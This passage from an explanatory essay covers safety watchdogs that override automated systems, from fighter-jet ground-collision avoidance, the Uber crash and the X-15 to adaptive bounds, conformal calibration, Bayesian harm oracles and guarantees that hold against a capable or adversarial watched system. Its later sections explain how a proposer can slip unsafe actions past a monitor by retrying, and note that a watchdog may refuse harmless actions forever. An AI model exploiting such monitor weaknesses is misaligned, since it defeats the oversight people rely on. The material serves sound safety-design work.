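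Putting collision prevention last makes sense even in a collision-avoidance system, because the system prevents collisions only if pilots leave it on. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical in getting pilots to accept the system. They also cite a pilot who predicted that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. This was one person's opinion, but the history of the six warning systems supports it.

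Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Their other reasons included its reliability in tests and its use of a familiar manoeuvre. The interviews explain why pilots accepted the system but don't measure how often pilots in ordinary squadrons leave it on.

Pilots also have some control over the margin. A "norm" setting has buffers large enough for most flying, while a "min" setting shrinks them for low-level flight and gives less protection. Better predictions can reduce both missed dangers and needless interventions. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, engineers adjusted the system's trajectory predictions, recoveries and buffers after 2010 to widen its protection while making needless recoveries less likely.

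Pilots can also trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects Auto GCAS to save him every time may fly more aggressively. The head-up display shows two arrows that move toward each other as a recovery approaches. Test pilots found them useful for anticipating the system, but the arrows could also help a pilot judge how much closer to the ground he can fly. If alert pilots started to wait until half a second remained, their timing would no longer distinguish them from unconscious pilots, and the system would interrupt them more often.

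### What the rescues show

In May 2016, the student pilot did not respond to his instructor's repeated calls to recover. The student told Thuloweit that he woke to hear the word "recover", saw the ground approaching and immediately started to pull up. The aircraft had already begun its automatic recovery. His pull helped, but a system that only gave warnings would have depended on him waking in time.

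The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the figures at 13 pilots and 12 F-16s in *Auto GCAS*. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated the higher figures in December 2026 when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

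Neither the laboratory nor the company reports the number of needless activations alongside these counts. The rescues show that the system can save lives, but not how many times it interrupts pilots for each life saved. The test record doesn't show this either. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, or about 16 per flight, so the testers must have been triggering them deliberately. They learned a lot about whether the recovery works, but a fair estimate of false alarms would need many hours of ordinary flying.

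The system also misses some dangers. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accident that had already happened. They could have tried to catch some of the rest with wider buffers or fewer restrictions on when it acts, but this would have risked more needless recoveries and more pilots switching the system off.

### The car that waited too long

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, while travelling at about 44 miles an hour. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of her earlier movement, so it did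 not correctly predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Even then, the car did not brake hard. Uber's developers had worried that false alarms would make it brake or swerve violently, so they had programmed a one-second delay, called "action suppression", before any emergency manoeuvre. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, and the human operator had a chance to take over. When the delay ended, only 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The car was designed to brake at full force only if this could avoid the collision completely, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. It hit Herzberg at about 39 miles an hour.

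When the software recognised the danger, the car was about 22 metres from her. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would not quite have stopped it in time, but could have reduced the impact speed to less than 20 miles an hour, ignoring any delay in the brakes. Uber's rule provided for braking to prevent a collision, but not to make an unavoidable one less severe.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures and supervision of operators. The delay was one of several causes, but it made the car's safety depend on a person reacting within about a second after a long period with little to do. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking while its own software was driving.

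Both Uber and the designers of Auto GCAS delayed intervention to reduce false alarms. Auto GCAS waits only as long as its recovery would still work, whereas Uber's software waited one second regardless of how much time was left. A watchdog can avoid this mistake by checking a delay as it would any other action, to see whether the fallback would still work afterward. If it would, the watchdog can use the delay to gather evidence. Otherwise it has to act immediately, even if the alarm may be false.

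This rule would have helped in Tempe only if the software had recognised the possible danger earlier. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car probably could no longer have stopped by braking. A watchdog that starts checking only when a collision seems certain can therefore act too late even if it applies the rule correctly.

### When safe and dangerous situations look alike

A watchdog often has to decide before it can tell what is happening. Suppose a car's sensors detect a small shape in the road at night, either an empty cardboard box or a crouching child. Keeping the same speed is acceptable if it is a box but dangerous if it is a child. Wan and colleagues prove that $\bar\alpha + \beta + \delta \geq 1$ for any watchdog in this position. Here $\bar\alpha$ is the permitted risk of letting the car keep its speed when the shape is a child, and $\beta$ is the permitted rate of preventing this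 when the shape is a box. The third term, $\delta$, is the largest difference between the two situations in how often any test of the watchdog's information gives a particular answer. If $\delta = 0.3$, a test that answers "box" for 20 per cent of children can do so for at most 50 per cent of boxes.

Suppose the designers permit a missed-danger risk of 0.001. Then

$$\beta \geq 1 - 0.001 - 0.3 = 0.699,$$

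so the watchdog must refuse to let the car drive on in at least 69.9 per cent of the cases where the shape is only a box.

The proof takes two lines. Let $q_{\text{box}}$ and $q_{\text{child}}$ be the probabilities that the watchdog clears the action in each situation. Its decision is itself a test of the information, so the two probabilities can differ by at most $\delta$:

$$q_{\text{box}} \leq q_{\text{child}} + \delta.$$

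The designers require $q_{\text{child}} \leq \bar\alpha$ and $q_{\text{box}} \geq 1 - \beta$, and substituting these gives

$$1 - \beta \leq \bar\alpha + \delta.$$

The proof applies however the watchdog reaches its decision. Changing how the watched system makes decisions does not help either, because the limit concerns only what the watchdog can observe.

More observations can increase $\delta$, but they take time. For a common model of sensors with random noise, Wan and colleagues show that their upper bound on $\delta$ grows with the square root of the number of observations. If that bound is 0.1 after one observation, the watchdog needs at least 100 observations before it can reliably distinguish the situations. At 20 observations a second, 100 observations take five seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 100 metres. If the sensor's readings have the same distribution in both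 situations, no number of observations will help.

The limit also does not depend on how common children and boxes are. Suppose only one shape in a million is a child. A watchdog that always lets the car drive on would be wrong only once in a million encounters, yet it would fail every time there was a child. The limit applies to designers who promise a low risk whenever a child is there. If they promised only a low average risk across all encounters, they could get by with far fewer refusals, but that average would not show the danger to the child. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that designers who deliberately accept some risk have more options than the analysis covers.

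For designers who don't accept that risk, Wan and colleagues describe three ways to stay safe without resolving the ambiguity. One is to rule out the dangerous situation at design time. If the car runs only on a closed test track with a secure fence, the designers might be able to show that no child can reach the road. The watchdog could then let the car drive past the shape, though safety would depend on the fence.

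Another option is to allow only actions that are safe in both situations. The car could slow down early enough to stop if the shape turned out to be a child. In Tempe, the car was roughly 108 metres from Herzberg when it first detected her. Slowing at about 2 m/s², much more gently than in emergency braking, would have stopped it in time, even after half a second's delay. The software would not have needed to classify her as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle, only to slow the car for an object that might enter its path. However, the car would also slow for many objects that never move into its way.

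The remaining option is to use the fallback when no proposed action is safe in every situation the watchdog cannot rule out. If the shape appears only 30 metres ahead, gentle braking may no longer be enough, and the car may have to make an emergency stop. But the fallback has to be safe in all of those situations too. If the road behind is empty, an emergency stop is acceptable whether the shape is a box or a child. If a lorry may be following closely, the designers also have to keep the car slow enough beforehand or find a fallback that leaves the lorry room to stop.

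## Letting the bounds adapt without losing the guarantee

If a car's brakes might deliver only 6 m/s², a fixed worst-case bound keeps the car below 21.7 m/s when it is 50 metres from the wall, even on a day when they would deliver 8. The car drives slower than it needs to on such a day, but engineers have to check the bound only once, because the guarantee holds as long as the braking rate never falls below 6 m/s².

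Suppose instead that the watchdog measures the braking rate whenever the car slows down, and concludes that it is at least 7.5 m/s². The limit rises to

$$v \leq -7.5 \cdot 0.5 + \sqrt{(7.5 \cdot 0.5)^2 + 2 \cdot 7.5 \cdot 50} = 23.9 \text{ m/s},$$

which recovers about three-quarters of the speed that the worst-case assumption gave up. But if those readings came from a dry road and the next stretch is wet, the brakes may manage only 6 after all. At 23.9 m/s the car then needs almost 60 metres to stop, and it hits the wall at nearly 11 m/s. The old limit would have saved it.

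### The X-15 and its adaptive controller

Aircraft engineers met this problem early. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, made nearly 200 successful flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight controller called the MH-96. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reconstruct how the controller worked and how it may have failed.

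The MH-96 compared the aircraft's rotation with the rotation the pilot wanted, and multiplied the difference by a number called the gain to set how far the control surfaces moved. A high gain gives a quick, precise response, but if it is too high the aircraft overcorrects and starts to oscillate. The best value changes with speed and altitude. The other two X-15s used fixed gains, while the MH-96 adjusted its own. It filtered its output for oscillations of around half a cycle per second, where its designers expected instability. If the oscillations passed a threshold, it lowered the gain. Otherwise it raised it, so the gain stayed about as high as the aircraft could tolerate. Pilots generally rated the X-15-3 as highly as the other two aircraft or higher, especially during re-entry, when flight conditions changed fastest.

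On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the X-15-3's controls as it climbed. The aircraft drifted off its heading, began to descend at right angles to its flight path and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin but was left in an upside-down dive. The MH-96 then went into a sustained oscillation that prevented him from pulling out of the dive. The aircraft broke apart about 65,000 feet above sea level, and Adams died.

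Dydek and colleagues simulated the disturbance as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of its climb, spun and oscillated. The simulation did not fully match the real flight. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre was excessive on the real flight but normal in the simulation, and the simulated aircraft never came out of its spin. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the failure changed the aircraft so much that the gains the MH-96 chose were inadequate, even though it could adjust them. Its rule for adjusting them suited changes its designers expected, such as a change of speed, but not the sudden loss of most of a control surface's effectiveness.

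The adaptive controller was one of several causes of the accident. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, describe failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments that affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. Oversights in the design of the cockpit interface also contributed.

Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern replacement for the MH-96. It compensates for an unknown loss of control effectiveness and takes into account the known limit on how far each surface can move. When a surface reaches that limit, some error remains that no adjustment can remove. The controller calculates this part of the error and adapts only to the rest, so a surface at its limit doesn't cause it to adapt incorrectly. In the simulation, it recovered from the failure and completed the manoeuvre.

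They also claim that all 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. One simulated failure is weak evidence for this, especially since the designers knew which failure to prepare for. The new design is more persuasive as an example of what a guarantee for an adaptive system requires. Its designers specified in advance what might change and what would stay the same, and their proof covers adaptation only under those assumptions.

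### Letting only the watched system learn

To use adaptive control safely, engineers usually let the watched system learn and keep the watchdog fixed. Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can even test new control methods on real machines, because the watchdog's guarantee does not depend on how the watched system works.

In the car, the controller could learn to brake smoothly or to save fuel, and a mistake in its learning could not take the car past 21.7 m/s at 50 metres. But the limit would still be 21.7 m/s if the controller learned that the brakes were excellent, so a fixed watchdog also makes some good learning useless.

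The watchdog needs its own evidence about the braking rate and its own rule for using that evidence, and the safety proof has to cover the rule. If the watchdog relied on the controller's estimate, the controller would be setting its own limit, which breaks the no-bypass condition.

A fixed bound can also be wrong. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) point out that if the model's errors exceed those the designers allowed for, the guarantee may not apply to the real machine. A watchdog can't detect this problem if it never checks its assumptions.

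### Learning the size of the disturbance

Fisac and colleagues write the machine's motion as

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u, d(x)),$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command and $f$ is a known model. The disturbance $d(x)$ stands for everything the model leaves out, such as wind or weak brakes. The watchdog does not know $d(x)$, but for every state it has a set $\hat{D}(x)$ of values that the disturbance might take. It works out the recoverable set as a game against an opponent who always picks the worst value in $\hat{D}(x)$. Shrinking $\hat{D}(x)$ weakens the opponent, so the recoverable set grows.

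The watchdog shrinks $\hat{D}(x)$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from scattered measurements and gives a range of uncertainty at every point. The range is narrow near states the machine has visited and wide elsewhere. For example, a drone that has hovered at two metres has good data about the air at that height but little about the air near the floor. The resulting guarantee covers the worst case within $\hat{D}(x)$, but $\hat{D}(x)$ itself is correct only with high probability.

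The watchdog therefore also compares each new measurement with its estimate. If the measurements stop matching the estimate, it steps in before the machine reaches the edge of the recoverable set, because the calculated edge may no longer be right.

This check can give useful warning only if the disturbance changes gradually. Let $s$ be the distance between the true disturbance and the edge of $\hat{D}(x)$. If the disturbance and its bound change by at most $L_d$ and $L_{\hat{D}}$ per unit of movement through the states, and the state moves at a speed of at most $C$, then the bound is certain to stay correct for a time

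$$\Delta t = \frac{s}{(L_d + L_{\hat{D}})\,C}.$$

The time for which the learned minimum is certain to hold is the margin between it and the true value, divided by the fastest rate at which that margin can shrink. Suppose the car's true braking rate is 7.8 m/s², the learned minimum is 7.5 everywhere, and the true rate changes by at most 0.01 m/s² per metre of road. At 24 m/s, the learned minimum is certain to hold for $0.3/(0.01 \cdot 24) = 1.25$ seconds. If the road can turn to ice within a metre, cutting the braking rate by 6 m/s², that time falls to about two milliseconds.

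Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on a small four-rotor drone as it learned, by reinforcement learning, to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The watchdog used a very simple model that treated the drone as a single point with mass. The drone learned the path without crashing. The researchers then switched on a fan, a disturbance the drone had not met before. With the online check, the watchdog detected that its model no longer matched the drone's motion and kept the drone out of the region where the model had become unreliable. Without the check, the drone could hit the ground even though a robust safety policy was running.

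The fan test shows why a watchdog that learns must also be able to rely less on what it has learned. But the test used only one drone, which had somewhere to retreat to. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the game and the Gaussian process need a lot of computing and scale poorly with the number of variables. They used examples with few variables and suggest splitting larger problems into loosely connected parts.

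*Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which cites their framework, addresses controllers that plan inside a learned model of the world. It combines robust planning with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of the range around each new prediction.

### Leaving the revision to people

Manheim proposes that people review the limits as conditions change, because machine-learning systems miss changes of context that a person would notice. But these systems run far faster than people, which is often why they are used. He therefore proposes that software look for a change point, when the statistical pattern of the data shifts, and call for a person only then.

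In his example of software that bans propaganda accounts, the software could stop itself after detecting a change and wait for a review, or keep running but leave the new data out of its training until someone had looked at them. The reviewers could check whether the same shift appeared in other sources of data. If it did, it would probably be part of a wider trend and not an attack on this system.

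For the car, a simple detector could add up how far each measured braking rate falls short of 7.5 m/s² and raise an alarm when the total reaches 2. If worn brakes slow the car at only 7.0 m/s², each stop adds 0.5 and the alarm comes after four stops. At 6.5 m/s², it comes after two. Lowering the alarm level would give earlier warnings, but random variation in the readings would cause more false alarms.

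The review may take a day, and the car needs a speed limit in the meantime. The watchdog can return to the worst-case limit of 21.7 m/s by itself, so that only raising the limit again requires a person's approval. A slow review then keeps the car at the lower limit for longer but doesn't make it less safe.

A detector can miss a change that happens slowly enough. If engineers reset the reference value to the recent average every month, brakes that get slightly worse each month may never trigger the alarm. An attacker could exploit this by shifting the data a little at a time.

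Manheim proposed the idea in 2018 as a stopgap that would not make a system provably safe, and he knew of no system that worked this way. He also expected disagreement over how cautious the envelope should be, since several parties would have to agree on it.

### Adjusting the margin after each failure

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, need neither a model of the surroundings nor a reviewer. Their method uses one number per step, the loss $\ell$, which runs from 0 if the last decision turned out well to 1 if it turned out as badly as possible. Another number, $\lambda$, sets how cautious the next decision will be. After each step,

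$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the average loss that the designers are willing to accept and $\eta$ is the step size. In this form, a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. It follows Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who apply the method to language-model agents. Lekeufack and colleagues state the same rule with the sign reversed.

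Suppose $\lambda$ is the distance in metres that the watchdog adds to the car's stopping distance. The loss is 1 if the car stops less than 2 metres from the wall, which counts as a near miss, and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.3$, a near miss adds 28.5 centimetres to the margin and a clean stop removes 1.5 centimetres, so 19 clean stops reverse the increase from one near miss. The margin grows if near misses happen more often than once in 20 stops and shrinks if they happen less often.

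The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. If $L_n$ is the total loss after $n$ steps, then $\lambda_n = \lambda_0 + \eta(L_n - \alpha n)$, and therefore

$$\frac{L_n}{n} = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_n - \lambda_0}{\eta n}.$$

The average loss can stay well above $\alpha$ only if $\lambda$ keeps rising. But suppose there is some level $\bar\lambda$ at which the watchdog is so cautious that losses stop. Then $\lambda$ can overshoot that level by at most one step, which gives

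$$\frac{L_n}{n} \leq \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

If the car starts with no margin and a margin of 3 metres would prevent every near miss, the second term is $11/n$. Near misses can then make up at most 16 per cent of the first 100 stops and 6.1 per cent of the first 1,000. The proof holds for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses, as long as a safe level of caution exists. For machines that need several steps before extra caution takes effect, Lekeufack and colleagues replace the 1 in the formula with that number of steps.

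They tested the rule in three simulations. In one, a robot had to cross a crowded area where the pedestrians' movements came from drone video of real people. The rule adjusted how strongly the robot avoided people, with a target distance of 2 metres.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring pedestrians | 8.6 s | yes |
| Conformal rule, smallest step size | 20.0 s | yes |
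| Conformal rule, three larger step sizes | 16.2–17.4 s | no |
| Error ranges around predicted pedestrians, three settings | 24.7–27.2 s | yes |
| Always cautious | never arrived | no |

The planner with error ranges widened them after any wrong prediction, even one about a pedestrian far away. Sometimes the ranges left the robot no path, and pedestrians walked into it while it stood still. The conformal rule responded only to how close the robot actually came to people, but with the smallest step size it adapted too slowly to prevent a collision. In the runs without a collision, the robot still passed within 1.3 metres of someone, because the guarantee covers the average over time, not each moment. All these results come from a single scene.

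In another simulation, the rule set the speed of a conveyor belt so that a robot would fail to grasp at most 5 per cent of the items. Over 1,000 runs, it performed as well as a method that knew the best speed for that target in advance. The task suits the rule well because failed grasps are frequent and do little harm, and the robot can count them.

If the same rule with $\alpha = 0.05$ were applied to actual crashes, it would allow the car to hit the wall on about one trip in 20. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and they recommend monitoring individual actions separately to guard against those. Counting near misses helps only if they usually come before crashes. If a harm can happen only once, there are no later steps to bring the average down.

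A long safe period can also make the rule too lax. After 1,000 clean stops, $\lambda$ in the example would fall from 0 to −15, and it would take 64 consecutive near misses to raise it to 3. This would not violate the bound, since 64 failures in 1,064 stops is about 6 per cent. Overman and Bayati kept $\lambda$ from falling below zero in one of their tests. With that floor, the car would need only 11 consecutive near misses to reach a margin of 3 metres.

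The watchdog also has to find out about its failures. Overman and Bayati show that the bound grows by $D/n$ if reports arrive up to $D$ steps late. Random errors in the reports average out over time, but consistent errors do not. For example, a car that recorded only half its near misses could hold the recorded rate at 5 per cent while the true rate was 10 per cent.

Designers can avoid learning from real failures by choosing $\lambda$ beforehand, from trials in a simulator or past data. Lekeufack and colleagues give a version of the method for this. With $n$ trials, the designers choose the least cautious setting whose average loss is no more than

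$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}.$$

The next decision then has an expected loss of at most $\alpha$, if more caution never increases the loss and the new case is statistically like the trials. For a target of 5 per cent, 100 trials may include at most four complete failures. For a target of one in a million, the designers would need at least 999,999 trials without a single failure, so this version is also impractical for very rare harms.

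*Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) combines the online rule with the control barrier functions that correcting watchdogs use. Its bound has the same form and still applies to the average loss.

### Keeping every plausible hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, want a watchdog to refuse a dangerous action before any harm occurs. They compare the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if the correct member is in the minority. If the committee instead acts on the highest risk any member predicts, it can't underestimate the true risk.

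Some theories are more plausible than others, so the watchdog gives each one a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose a car's watchdog considers three theories about the road ahead.

| Hypothesis | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if the car keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.1% |
| Wet | 9% | 5% |
| Icy | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is about 1.4 per cent. If the designers refuse anything above 10 per cent, a watchdog that uses this average lets the car continue.

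Bengio and colleagues rank the hypotheses from most to least probable and keep each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\theta$ of the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The watchdog then uses the highest chance of harm among these. With $\theta = 0.05$, it keeps the dry and wet hypotheses but drops the icy one, so it estimates a 5 per cent chance of harm and lets the car continue. With $\theta = 0.004$, it keeps all three, estimates a 90 per cent chance and refuses.

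Let $p^*$ be the probability that the watchdog gave the true hypothesis before it saw any evidence. If $\theta < \delta p^*$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the true hypothesis is always among those it keeps, and

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{true hypothesis}) \leq \max_{i \text{ kept}} P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hypothesis } i).$$

If the initial probability of ice was 10 per cent and the designers accept a 5 per cent chance that the guarantee fails, $\theta$ has to be below 0.005.

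The proof resembles an argument about gambling. In a fair game, a gambler with £1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. Because the true hypothesis generates the evidence, the inverse of its probability behaves like the gambler's money and does not rise on average. The probability therefore has at most a one in 20 chance of ever falling below a twentieth of its starting value. If the probability stays above $\delta p^*$, it also stays above $\theta$, and the watchdog keeps the hypothesis.

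Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if an arm pays out too much. The agent is rewarded for high payouts, so its goal conflicts with safety. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines the average payouts, giving 1,024 hypotheses, and each run lasts up to 25 steps. Over 10,000 runs, the results depended strongly on $\theta$. When $\theta$ was close to 1, the watchdog rarely refused anything and the machine often exploded. When $\theta$ was close to 0, the watchdog refused almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With values in between, the watchdog performed much like one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

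The proof covers only the cautious end of this range. Because all the hypotheses start out equally probable, $\theta$ has to be below about 0.00005 for $\delta = 0.05$. With larger values of $\theta$, the estimates were still above the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous actions, where overestimates mattered least. For actions with a true risk of 50 per cent, large values of $\theta$ usually gave estimates that were too low.

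The experiment also shows that a limit on the risk of each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. With a limit of 10 per cent, even a watchdog that knew the true hypothesis allowed frequent explosions. If each of 25 actions carried a 10 per cent risk, the chance of at least one explosion would be $1 - 0.9^{25}$, or about 93 per cent.

Bengio and colleagues list six open problems, the first of which is that the watchdog may refuse too much. A simple theory can fit all the evidence and still wrongly predict harm from a harmless action. If no observation contradicts the theory, the watchdog may refuse that action forever. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to rule such theories out. The other problems include computing the probabilities at all, finding the most cautious plausible theory quickly enough, and turning a description of harm in ordinary language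 into something a machine can calculate. A neural network would probably have to approximate the calculation, and an agent might learn to find actions whose risk the network underestimates.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and several of the same colleagues propose a larger plan to build a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without pursuing goals in it and could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Such a guardrail might use the 2024 bound to decide what to refuse, though judging an agent's actions would require a world model far more complex than the slot machine.

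### When the surroundings change suddenly

Suppose the car has driven on dry roads for months and then hits a patch of ice. All four methods depend on assumptions that the ice might violate.

| Method | What it assumes | What can happen on the ice |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the disturbance | The disturbance changes gradually and its estimated range is right | The learned limit is too high until new readings contradict it |
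| Review by people | Software detects the change, and people set sensible limits | The old limits apply until the alarm |
| Conformal rule | Some level of caution is safe, and the watchdog learns of its failures | The margin grows only after failures |
| Keeping plausible hypotheses | The true hypothesis is in the collection, with enough initial probability | The car is safe if the collection includes sudden ice, but it may have driven slowly for months |

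The conformal rule can adapt very slowly in this case. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 75 metres more to stop than one that brakes at 8 m/s². With a step size of 0.3, $\lambda$ would grow that much only after more than 260 failures. With a step size a hundred times larger, three failures would be enough, but every clean stop would cut the margin by 1.5 metres.

With the Bayesian method, whether the guarantee covers a change depends on how the designers describe the possibilities. A hypothesis can cover a whole sequence of events, such as "dry until tonight and icy afterwards". Until tonight, it predicts the same observations as "always dry", so evidence gathered before then can't favor one over the other. If the designers included it and set $\theta$ low enough, the watchdog has kept it and the guarantee covers the change. If they left it out, the guarantee doesn't cover the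 change, and months of good evidence for a dry road don't show whether it will stay dry tonight.

Detecting a change is not always enough, because tightening a bound can leave the machine outside it. If the car is 50 metres from the wall at 23.9 m/s when the watchdog detects that the road is wet, the limit drops to 21.7 m/s and the car is already going too fast. For the car to stop in time, the watchdog would have had to detect the wet road almost 10 metres earlier. Readings taken during hard braking come too late. A thermometer showing that the air is close to freezing can warn sooner, so the watchdog can return to the worst-case limit while the car still has room to slow down.

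## Making the guarantee independent of the watched system

The proof by induction behind most watchdogs would still hold if the watched system were replaced with a far more capable one, but it assumes that the check never makes a mistake. Real checks sometimes do, and how often a mistake leads to harm can depend on the watched system. A more capable system can produce more proposals and may be better at finding the ones that the watchdog wrongly accepts.

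Wan and colleagues work out when a guarantee still holds after any such replacement. Their paper, a draft preprint from September 2026, contains proofs but no experiments. It starts with a widely used kind of check that does not give such a guarantee.

### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a building through any of 50 corridors, all dangerously slippery after a flood. Before the robot enters a corridor, its watchdog reads a moisture sensor there, which wrongly reports a dry floor 5 per cent of the time. If the robot's planner proposes one corridor and stops when the watchdog rejects it, the robot enters a slippery corridor 5 per cent of the time.

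Planners usually try again, however. If the sensors' errors are independent, a check that wrongly admits a bad action with probability $\alpha$ admits at least one in $k$ tries with probability

$$1 - (1-\alpha)^k.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 0.40 after 10 tries and 0.92 after 50. Retrying is enough, even if the planner is not hostile and has no information about the sensors' errors, because a refusal only leads to another proposal, while the first wrong acceptance sends the robot into the corridor. The same thing happens if the planner submits all 50 corridors at once and the robot takes the shortest one that passes.

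The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. If all the checks relied on the same reading and always erred together, the probability would stay at 5 per cent however often the planner tried. If no two errors occurred together, it would reach 50 per cent after 10 tries and 100 per cent after 20.

Designers can compensate with a stricter check. An error rate of 0.1 per cent keeps the total risk over 50 proposals to at most 5 per cent, but only if the planner cannot make more than 50. A faster planner that made 5,000 proposals would need a check with an error rate of 0.001 per cent for the same limit, and that check would probably also refuse many more dry corridors.

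A planner that could tell which sensors were wrong would not need to retry. In 92 per cent of cases, at least one of the 50 sensors wrongly reports a dry floor, and the planner could propose that sensor's corridor first. A guarantee that covers every possible planner therefore has to limit the chance that the watchdog would accept at least one of the possible bad actions, which can be much higher than the chance that it would accept a particular bad action.

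### Certifying the whole set of actions

In Wan and colleagues' design, the watchdog computes the set $\hat{A}$ of all actions it would accept, without relying on any information from the watched system. An action is safe if it keeps the system within its bounds and leaves the fallback able to take over. Let $S(x)$ be the set of safe actions in the true state $x$. As before, the fallback replaces any proposal outside $\hat{A}$.

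The set fails if it contains even one unsafe action. Wan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case over all watched systems,

$$P(\text{the machine carries out an unsafe proposal}) = P(\hat{A} \not\subseteq S(x)).$$

If the machine carries out an unsafe proposal, that action must have been in $\hat{A}$, so the set has failed. The probability on the left therefore cannot exceed the one on the right. A watched system that can observe the true state and the accepted set could propose an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. The machine would carry it out, so this system would do harm every time the set fails, and the two probabilities are equal.

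The imagined system is extremely capable and may be trying to cause harm. It may have access to every past sensor error and coordinate its proposals over time. A real replacement may choose actions much better than its predecessor did, but it cannot do more damage through the watchdog than the imagined system could.

A second result covers a whole run of $T$ decisions. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the highest probability that the set fails at decision $t$, and let $\eta$ be the probability that the designers' case for the fallback turns out to be wrong. Then

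$$P(\text{leaving the bounds}) \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar\alpha_t + \eta.$$

If no set fails and the case for the fallback holds, every step is either a safe action or a fallback that works, so the system stays within its bounds. It can leave them only if something fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances of failure. With 1,000 decisions, a one-in-a-million chance of failure at each, and a chance $\eta$ of one in 10,000 that the case for the fallback fails, the bound is 0.0011. If the chance of failure at each decision is one in 1,000, the sum reaches 1 and the bound is useless.

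The car approaching a wall shows how a watchdog can build a suitable set. At 1 metre per second, the correcting watchdog with $\gamma = 1$ limited the acceleration to $d - 1.5$, where $d$ is the distance to the wall in metres. If the sensor shows only that the distance is between 1.8 and 2.2 metres, the watchdog uses the shorter distance and accepts accelerations from $-1$ to 0.3. As long as the true distance is in that range, every acceleration in the set is safe. If the range is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance that the set contains an unsafe acceleration is at most 5 per cent, whether the watched system makes one proposal or fifty from that reading. This is because all the proposals are checked against the same estimate, whereas the robot's watchdog could make a new mistake with each corridor.

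In general, the watchdog keeps a set of states that it cannot rule out and accepts only actions that are safe in all of them. If it checks safety exactly rather than by random sampling, all the statistical risk comes from the state estimate. A single number $\Gamma$, the chance that the true state is ever outside the estimated set during the run, then replaces the sum over decisions, and the bound becomes $\Gamma + \eta$.

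The estimate has to be right about every variable at once. If the state consists of 13 numbers and the watchdog has a separate 95 per cent range for each, all 13 ranges will be correct only 51 per cent of the time if the errors are independent. To get all 13 right 95 per cent of the time without assuming independence, the watchdog has to widen each range from 1.96 to about 2.89 standard deviations on either side.

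According to Wan and colleagues, a reliable set is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that no watched system can get an unsafe proposal past the watchdog more often than a stated rate. Together with a certified fallback and no bypass, it is also sufficient for staying within the bounds. It isn't necessary for that, because an action that counts as unsafe here may still turn out well. For instance, a car that can no longer brake in time might avoid a collision by swerving. A system whose watchdog fails the condition might never have an accident, but its safety would depend partly on the watched system, and engineers would have to re-examine that safety each time the watched system was replaced.

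### Conditions that a replacement can break

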